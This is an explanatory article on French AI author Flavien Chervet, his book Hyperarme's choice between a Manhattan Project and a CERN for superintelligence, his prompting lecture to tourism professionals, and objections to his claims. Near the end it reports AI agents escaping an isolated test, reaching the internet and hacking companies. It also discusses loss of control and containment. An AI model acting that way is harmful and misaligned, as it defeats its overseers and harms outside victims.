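# Flavien Chervet's French podcast, YouTube and television appearances on AI

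## Who Flavien Chervet is and what he argues in his books

Flavien Chervet (born 1993) is a French author, lecturer and entrepreneur who writes about artificial intelligence. He published four books between 2023 and 2025. The first two are about making things with AI, and the last two are about superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Hyperarme* (2025) presents the arrival of such systems as a choice between a weapon and cooperation between nations.

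### Career and roles

In *Intelligences numériques*, the slides from an October 2025 lecture, Chervet describes himself as a lecturer, entrepreneur, author, "philo-poète", poet and digital artist. He founded Studio Entremondes ("between worlds") and leads two AI meetup groups, IA Générale Paris and IA Lyon. These details come from his closing slide, which is partly an advertisement, so they are good evidence of how he presents himself but not of how much each role amounts to.

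Chervet's most substantial post is at IRIIG, the International Research Institute for Innovation & Growth, where he is co-founder and innovation director. Despite its name, IRIIG presents itself mainly as a school, the first devoted entirely to innovation management, and it teaches through experiment and learning by doing. Its entry for the 2023 Transition Forum also describes it as a talent incubator that bases its teaching on learning how to learn, which it presents as the one skill that does not go out of date. The company database Motherbase places the school in Lyon and reproduces a profile in which Stephan Galy calls himself its founder, so Galy is presumably another co-founder.

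Chervet teaches people to use AI, brings enthusiasts together and writes for the general public. None of his listed roles is in machine-learning research. His forecasts about AI are therefore those of an observer and practitioner, and their credibility depends on the arguments and sources he gives.

In October 2023, de Sousa Cardoso and Parise (2023) published a French handbook on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. In their acknowledgements, they thank Chervet as one of three outside experts with whom they compared views. This is thin evidence of his standing, but it shows that other French authors in the field were consulting him within a year of ChatGPT's release.

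### The four books

*Hypercreation* (2023) is an essay on AI and creativity, a subject new to most readers at the time. Older AI systems mainly sorted or analysed data, for example to filter mail or recommend films. Generative AI, as de Sousa Cardoso and Parise explain, uses very large statistical models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data and can then make new data of the same kind. Programs that make pictures or write verse might rival painters and poets more obviously than programs that classify paintings, which gave Chervet, a poet and digital artist, a personal stake in the question.

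Generative AI also spread fast. According to De Sousa Cardoso and Parise, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days, while Instagram took 900. But in a 2022 Ipsos survey they cite, the French were the least likely of the populations compared to agree that AI products have more advantages than drawbacks. AI's role in creative work had also become a practical matter for authors, including De Sousa Cardoso and Parise themselves. They used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to check facts and suggest wording, told their readers so, and made the final decision on every passage themselves.

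*Hyperprompt* (2024) is a manual on writing prompts, the instructions people give to generative AI systems. Université de Bordeaux's *L'art du prompt* traces the word to computing, where it meant the command line, and treats prompting as an essential skill because the phrasing of a request affects the answer. Someone used to a search engine types a few keywords, but a chatbot can do much more with a paragraph that specifies its role, the situation, the desired output and the method. In his October 2025 lecture, Chervet showed the difference by requesting a job description first in a single sentence and then in a long brief of that kind.

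De Sousa Cardoso and Parise had given prompting one chapter of fewer than twenty pages. A year later, Chervet gave it a whole book, *Hyperprompt*, for people who want better results from the tools they already have. He bills it as the French reference manual on the subject, but that claim would need support from sales figures or reviews.

Chervet's two books of 2025 have a different subject. *Hyperarme* ("hyperweapon") is an essay on the geopolitics of AI. *HELO* is a comic about the arrival of superintelligences, which Chervet classes as *prospective*, the French term for the methodical study of possible futures. This sets it a little apart from ordinary science fiction, since *prospective* offers scenarios for readers to think through and prepare for. A comic can also bring the same concern to people who would never open an essay on geopolitics.

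Over three years, Chervet moved from what people can make with AI, to how they should instruct it, to what happens when it surpasses them. The tone changed considerably. In 2023, de Sousa Cardoso and Parise, writing for much the same public as a prompting manual, set out to dispel unfounded fears about AI. Two years later, Chervet was writing about weapons of mass destruction. He took up the dangers of AI without giving up his enthusiasm for its uses. In October 2025, with *Hyperarme* already on his list of publications, he was still telling a professional audience that prompting is a key skill for every trade.

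The word "creation" links *Hypercreation* and *Hyperarme*. *Hyperarme* belongs to a series called *Les Artifices de la Création*, which the Grenoble publisher Nullius in verba began in 2023, the year it published *Hypercreation*. The earlier essay is about people creating with the help of machines, while in *Hyperarme* the machine itself is the creation and the worry is whether its makers can keep control of it.

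### The argument of *Hyperarme*

*Hyperarme* has 322 small-format pages, with graphs, tables and a glossary, which suggests it is meant for non-specialists. Its subtitle, *anatomie d'une intranquilité planétaire*, means roughly "anatomy of a planetary disquiet"; *intranquillité* is a literary word that French readers know mostly from the title of Fernando Pessoa's *Book of Disquiet*. The catalogue of the French defence ministry's digital libraries lists the book under cooperation, artificial intelligence and the military applications of artificial intelligence. It also lists Chervet as coordinator of the series in which the book appeared, so its inclusion is not an outside editor's endorsement.

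The catalogue's five-sentence summary of the book gives Chervet's thesis and the order of its steps, but it leaves out his evidence for each step, the objections he considers, and the institutions he would build.

Chervet starts from the forecast that artificial superintelligences are coming, which he states without a date or conditions. He means systems well beyond the chatbots of 2025, and beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI) too. According to the notes to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, a French podcast episode of November 2026, AGI can carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks, while a superintelligence would beat the best humans in nearly every field, including scientific research, engineering, medicine and social skills. A machine that outdoes the best engineers and negotiators would presumably also outdo the best weapons designers and strategists,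 so a general staff would have reason to take an interest.

Chervet treats the arrival of superintelligence as settled, but he argues that humanity as a whole can still choose what to do with it. He names the two options after two famous scientific projects of the twentieth century.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States tested one in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month.

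CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to collaborate on research that none of them could easily afford alone. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

The two names are well chosen because the projects had so much in common. Both gathered leading physicists, needed public money on a scale no university could supply, and dealt with the inside of the atom. They differed in purpose, in secrecy and in who shared the results. The comparison implies, though this is not spelled out in the summary, that these differences depend on the institution that houses the science.

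On what Chervet calls the Manhattan Project path, humanity makes AI the most dangerous weapon of mass destruction in history, while on the CERN path AI becomes the occasion for the greatest international cooperation in history. These two paths leave out any middle course, such as a treaty that only limits certain uses, and the option of not building superintelligence at all.

The usual reason for taking the first road is fear of a rival. *La vie 3.0*, the French edition of the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, opens with a fictional team secretly building a very powerful AI. The team members know the project is extremely dangerous, but they carry on for essentially the reason that, in Tegmark's telling, brought the best physicists to the Manhattan Project. They believe that if they aren't first, someone less idealistic will be. Each participant can reason this way in good faith, and the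 result is a race that none of them wanted. The passage also shows that people were comparing AI to the bomb well before *Hyperarme*. Chervet adds a named alternative from the history of the same science.

The last step gives the stakes, which the summary calls vertiginous: keeping control of our creation. The word "weapon" first brings to mind something like a bomb, which is dangerous because of what its owner might do with it. Chervet's closing phrase implies a different danger, that a superintelligence might escape whoever built it, including the winner of the race. If so, the Manhattan Project path is bad even for the country that comes first, and the case for cooperation rests on self-interest rather than goodwill between states.

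The phrase has a second possible meaning, however, because "control" can be technical (whether engineers can make a system do what they intend) or political (whether societies can decide what such systems are for). The common argument for the technical worry, given in Zoom Tech's notes, is that an AI able to improve itself could speed up its own development without human intervention. An international laboratory would not in itself remove that problem, but it might give researchers more time to work on it, since a team with no competitor has less reason to hurry. It would address the political question more directly, by giving many countries a say. Chervet's thesis depends most on the step from "cooperate" to "keep control", which needs a separate argument for each meaning.

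## What he says in interviews and public talks

Searches for Chervet's name with the French interview programmes Thinkerview, Sismique, GDIY, Antithèse, Le Crayon and Legend found no page about an appearance. He may still have given interviews there or elsewhere, but the only talk with documents to work from is his October 2025 lecture to tourism professionals in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region.

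### The occasion

The slides of *Intelligences numériques* are on the regional tourism board's website for professionals, in a file dated 7 October. Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes Tourisme's *Programme Sommets du Tourisme 2025* (2025) lists a session that morning on AI "at the heart of tomorrow's tourism", titled *Rêver, Agir, Construire* ("dream, act, build"). The programme names no speakers, so the evidence that the slides come from this session is the shared date, subject and publisher. The file name contains "1-3", perhaps because Chervet gave the first of three presentations. If so, he spoke for only part of the ninety-minute session.

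The organisers showed their interest in AI by holding the session in the main chamber and scheduling nothing against it, while seven workshops on matters such as rail travel, older customers and film shoots shared a one-hour slot on each of the two days. There is no record of how the audience received the lecture. Even a recording with view counts and comments would be weak evidence that it persuaded anyone, because views measure reach and commenters are self-selected.

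Chervet subtitled the lecture "at the heart of a civilisational revolution" and began with the revolution in foundation models. These are large AI models that learn from broad collections of data and can be applied to many different tasks. He then used ten of the twenty slides to demonstrate that range with text, images, music and computer code.

### The job advertisement

The first demonstration compares two prompts that ask for a job description for an innovation project manager. The short one is fourteen words in French. The long one has four parts, runs to about 160 words, and concerns a real employer in the region, Vulcania, a volcano theme park near Clermont-Ferrand.

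| Part of the long prompt | What Chervet puts in it | What the short prompt leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role | An expert in human resources and employer branding, who writes clear, original job descriptions with some humour | The tone, and whether the text should attract people or just list duties |
| Situation | Vulcania's head of human resources wants someone creative and experienced, who knows generative AI, to devise new attractions and speed up the staff's move to digital tools | The employer, the place, the duties and the kind of candidate |
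| Request | A job description to find this person | Nothing |
| Method | Take facts and wording from the park's page on social responsibility, use a surprising metaphor, include humour, be very thorough | The source material, the style and the length |

The request is nearly the same in both versions. The longer one only adds context, most of which a human copywriter would also need. Someone given just the short version would have to guess the employer and the duties, and would probably write an advertisement that could belong to any company. So the skill involved is largely writing a good brief, which an experienced manager may already know how to do.

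This works well as a teaching example, but it is a weak test. Chervet changes the role, the facts and the instructions all at once, so his audience cannot tell which of them matters most. Calling the model an expert might add little once it has the facts about the park. The slides also contain only the prompts, not the resulting advertisements.

The long prompt has a gap too, because it calls for a very thorough job description but doesn't include a salary, type of contract or start date. A chatbot might leave these blank or fill them with plausible inventions, and the prompt has no instructions about which to do. Vulcania's head of human resources would have to check the result line by line before publishing it.

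One of the requirements Chervet gives for the imaginary candidate is knowledge of prompt engineering, the skill he was teaching.

### From a landscape to a jewel

In the next demonstration, Chervet uses a one-sentence prompt to ask an image editor to add a hotel complex at the end of a path, perfectly integrated into the landscape. The prompt can be shorter than the one for the job advertisement because the photograph supplies most of the context. A tourism developer could use the edited image to show a town council what a project might look like before paying an architect for drawings. The same edit could also give holidaymakers a false picture of a place.

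The longest demonstration promises a unique jewel concept in five minutes. It goes through four stages:

1. Chervet gives a chatbot the role of a celebrated jeweller and asks for four artists from far outside jewellery, with colourful, graphic and abstract styles. The chatbot must then propose one jewel inspired by each.
2. The user picks a concept. The chatbot condenses it into a single English sentence of visual keywords, including the artist's name, and adds a fixed ending that calls for a black background, fine detail and a realistic look. This sentence is evidently meant for an image generator.
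3. The chatbot writes another English sentence, this time describing an opera with piano to suit the jewel. It has to start with "An opera", describe the style, and then give the theme of the lyrics after the word "about".
4. The chatbot writes the code for a web page with the picture and a music player on the left. On the right go the jewel's name, a poetic description and a box for the visitor's email address.

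In the second and third stages, the chatbot writes prompts for other AI systems, so the user doesn't need to know how to prompt an image or music generator. For each stage, Chervet supplies a template and a worked example, and the chatbot fills in the template. The code in the last stage then loads "bijou.png" and "musique.mp3", presumably the names under which the user has saved the picture and the song.

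The user still makes many of the decisions. In the script, a person chooses among the four concepts, decides that the music should be an opera, and lays out the page down to its dark grey background and the width of its margins. The strongest support in the slides for the word "revolution" is that the user no longer needs to know how to draw, compose or write code. One person can rough out in a few minutes what would otherwise take an illustrator, a musician and a web designer.

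However, this is only a rough version. A convincing picture of a ring does not show that a goldsmith could make it, or at what price. The web page has a similar limit, since Chervet asks only for HTML and CSS, the languages that set a page's content and appearance. The email box would look finished, but it would not store addresses until someone connected it to a service that did. This hardly matters to a tourism office trying out ideas, but one that wants a working product may still have to pay most of the cost.

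### Practical use and danger

Chervet follows the demonstrations with three slides that contain only titles. The first, "the music speeds up", is probably about the pace of progress. The second, "from an answer to a result", fits the order of the demonstrations, which begin with text and end with a web page, but he may also have meant AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps instead of just replying. The third is on "the place of authenticity". He had just used an artist's name in an image prompt to borrow that artist's style, which made the subject hard to avoid, but the slides don't include his view of it.

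The written material contains almost nothing about danger, which dominates the book *Hyperarme*. The text of the slides doesn't mention the book's concerns of weapons, loss of control and international rivalry, and the book itself appears only in the closing list of publications. Superintelligence also appears only in that list, in the description of the comic *HELO*, although an earlier slide includes an invitation to "join the adventure" on the comic's website.

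The slides don't show what Chervet said aloud, so he may have talked about the risks at any point, most naturally when he reached *HELO*. Both books date from the same year as the lecture, so the difference is weak evidence that he changed his mind. The audience is a simpler explanation. People who run hotels and visitor attractions can use a better job advertisement the same week, but few of them will ever have a say in whether governments build superintelligence together or compete to build it.

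## How his claims about superintelligence stand up to objections

*Hyperarme* rests on three claims: superintelligence is coming, rivalry would turn it into a weapon, and international cooperation on the model of CERN is the alternative. The critics below respond to AI companies, journalists or the general idea, not to Chervet.

### Superintelligence is coming

The best recent support comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually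 all tasks before 2028, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence.

Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The main reason for the change was a study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by the independent evaluators METR. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

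METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That fits the forecasters' figure of a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even a straight-line projection of the recent pace, with no further acceleration from AI improving itself, puts the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027. The group's other simple projections give dates as late as mid-2028.

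This evidence has weak points. It comes from one company, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR concluded that growth in computing power does not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. A speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance under the forecasters' model, and they are not sure why the model was wrong.

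Their record is mixed too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a little more cautious about the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

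In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, which would have been unnecessary if AI already had general intelligence. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can contribute to very hard intellectual work, but weaker evidence that it can manage such work alone.

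Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who used to lead AI research at Meta, replied to Wang that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. His more serious argument compares quantities of data. 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his estimate that nearly all the public text on the internet amounts to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the word-like units that language models process. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through sight. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world.

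The arithmetic is correct, but it compares raw data rather than useful information. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and children born blind learn to reason well without any visual input. Leading models also learn from images and from practice at tasks, so an argument against learning from text alone only partly applies to them.

LeCun disputes how AI will become powerful more than whether it will. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI. These systems are meant to learn how their surroundings behave and to predict the results of their actions. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports a study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If that result holds widely,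 powerful AI may need a new method, but it may also need far less computing power, which would do little to reassure Chervet. An AI that took over AI research would also not need to be able to drive a car, and it might find the method that LeCun thinks is missing.

Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, objects to the talk of superintelligence itself in a DirectIndustry interview titled *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*. *Qui utilise la terminologie « superintelligence » ?*, a French article on Donald Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "superintelligence", lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who have adopted the new term. People now use the word loosely, so an executive's use of it is little evidence of what the product can do.

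But a sales motive doesn't make a forecast false, and the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause the work this marketing is supposed to promote. On 4 December 2026, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026) also presented Devillers's warning on the television channel Public Sénat that AI without guardrails is heading for major risks. She can reject the word "superintelligence" and still share much of Chervet's concern about control.

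Chervet's first claim is therefore a reasonable forecast, and a stronger one than when he published it in 2025, but it is not the settled fact he takes it for. The forecasts that best support him assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so the arrival of superintelligence is partly a choice.

### Rivalry would make it a weapon

A race can weaken the case for caution. Suppose two countries are building superintelligence and the first to finish decides the outcome. Careful work carries a 5% risk of losing control of the system, and hurried work 20%. A country that hurries always beats one that is careful, and if both take the same approach, each has an even chance. Each country values its own victory at 1, loss of control at 0, and its rival's victory somewhere in between. The numbers in this simple model are invented to illustrate the pattern.

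| What the countries do | Value to country A if B's victory is worth 0.5 to it | Value to country A if B's victory is worth 0.9 to it |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| A hurries, B is careful | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A is careful, B hurries | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Both hurry | 0.60 | 0.76 |

When a rival's victory is worth only 0.5, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hurry and get 0.60 when they could have had 0.71 by staying careful. When a rival's victory is worth 0.9, hurrying is better only if the other side hurries too, so two countries that could check on each other would both have reason to stay careful. Cooperation therefore depends largely on whether governments fear losing control more than losing the race. If governments accepted Chervet's emphasis on control, cooperation would be easier.

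Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described similar reasoning among its staff. He wrote that they understand the stakes but feel they must get there first because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Frustration Magazine's *L’IA va-t-elle vraiment « tous nous tuer » ?* (2026) quotes him and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

His account also raises an objection, because the racers he describes are companies that want customers and investors. A commercial race could end in loss of control without anyone setting out to build a weapon. Chervet could reply that governments are unlikely to leave such a technology to the market. In their report *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, study what would happen if the United States took charge. In *Securing Superintelligence*,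 their interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris calls a system more capable than all humans at everything "the decisive source of strategic advantage" and argues that it could design better biological weapons and the ultimate cyberweapon.

His brother, Edouard Harris, doubts that a superintelligence would give its owner much of an advantage at present, because nobody knows how to control one. He thinks people might keep a temporary, "slippery" hold on a system of roughly human ability, but could no more contain a superintelligence than a toddler could contain an adult. He finds biological weapons a closer comparison than nuclear ones, since germs can escape from a laboratory and harm the country that made them. This comparison fits Chervet's worry about control better than Chervet's own comparison to the Manhattan Project does.

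A state-run project would also need extraordinary security. The Harrises visited data centres with former special forces operators and intelligence officials, and found weaknesses in the sites, the electricity grid and the highly international research teams. They think perfect protection is practically impossible. Acceptable protection would require making attacks costlier and easier to detect, and threatening limited but meaningful retaliation. The United States would therefore have to accept some risk of escalation to protect the project.

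Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, reads the report as a warning against trying. He worries about the compromises to American values that such security would require and the concentration of power that would follow. The lead also might not last, since Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. This makes the danger in Chervet's second claim plausible, though "weapon" suggests more control than the winner would probably have.

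### A CERN for AI is the alternative

Chervet's third claim is strongest as an answer to the race, since rivals who jointly owned one project would have no competitor to hurry them. CERN shows that many governments can share a large, expensive scientific institution, but the comparison fits frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) less well.

| | CERN | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Member states pay annual contributions | Companies raise money from investors and customers |
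| Ownership of results | Results are open to everyone | Companies own their models and decide who may use them |
| Secrecy | The founding convention requires publication | Developers guard their methods, and most leading ones also guard the models |
| Military use | The convention rules out work for military purposes | Armed forces already use AI, for example in drones |
| Expertise | Physicists come from universities and public institutes in many countries | The leading researchers work mainly in a few companies |

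Money is probably the easiest of these differences to overcome, since states could pay for an AI laboratory. Moving the expertise would be harder, because governments would have to buy out companies, bring them in as partners or hire away their staff. Publication is the hardest problem. CERN's members lose nothing by publishing the discovery of a new particle, because it is of little use to a general or a company, whereas a recipe for superintelligence would be useful to both. An AI laboratory might therefore need both CERN's broad membership and the Manhattan Project's secrecy, and neither project had both.

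CERN's history also weakens the contrast between the two paths. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was a member, so CERN did not bring the main nuclear rivals together. Two of its founders also built atomic bombs, with Britain testing its first in 1952 and France in 1960, so cooperation on peaceful physics went on alongside the arms race.

A CERN for AI would therefore have to replace the national programmes, which CERN never did. That takes an agreement each side can check. Jeremie Harris says American officials who have dealt with China see no deal to make under present conditions, and that the hardware needed to verify one did not exist when he spoke. Labenz would still rather try to rebuild trust, however slim the chances, because he thinks people have more in common with the Chinese than with AI systems. Harris's objection is strong against signing a treaty now, but it is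 also a reason to develop the means of verification.

There are other options besides Chervet's two paths. Companies could keep building frontier AI under public supervision. Governments could agree on a slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Governments could also ban superintelligence. A slowdown or a ban would raise the same verification problem as a joint laboratory, but neither would require rivals to pool their best researchers and secrets.

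So far governments have moved mainly towards supervised private development. On 9 November 2026, President Macron launched the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. About 50 people joined the talks in Paris and online. According to *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026), they backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

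Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained the Call was too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and it asks for outside testing only "where appropriate". Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, so the Call cannot end the race between the two leading AI powers.

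According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight. These efforts support Chervet's view that governments see AI as a reason to cooperate, but they concern rules and oversight, and a shared laboratory would be a much larger commitment.

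### The French dispute over the warnings

Chervet's subject became a top story in the French news in September 2026, when Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that the posts drew tens of millions of views within hours. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and Noovo Info's *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026) opened with that statement.

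The following week Thibault Prévost, a columnist at the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, called the coverage a journalistic failure. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026), he says the industry is delighted by the media panic over the "whistleblower", the probabilities of extinction and a hacking attack by a "civilisation" of machines. Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, argues that the industry might gain because a vague existential risk attracts investors, lets AI companies write the rules, and draws attention away from present harms such as energy use and threatened jobs.

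There is still a good case for covering the warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also conceded that the company had no plan yet. Such an admission by a senior safety researcher about his own employer is news, whatever the reader thinks of the risk.

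The industry also benefits less clearly from fear of AI than Prévost and Benoit suggest. Becker (2026), in *C'est une IApocalypse !*, a Radio France newsletter, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI favour slowing down, while those of Meta and Nvidia oppose it. Becker also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman citing the safety situation as a reason not to take the company public. Fear may attract some investors, but in that case it delayed a chance to raise money.

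The critics have a stronger case about how journalists reported the story. Frustration Magazine called Coxon's claim sensationalist because he did not explain how or why AI would kill everyone. Yet the same article took loss of control seriously and gave an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a supposedly isolated test, connected to the internet and hacked several companies. Reporters can investigate an incident like that more easily than a probability of extinction, which mostly provides a headline. In October, Numerama's *L’IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?* (2026) more usefully examined five scenarios one by one, from biological weapons to nuclear war. It suggested that the most credible danger may be the effect of unemployment, disinformation and division on society.
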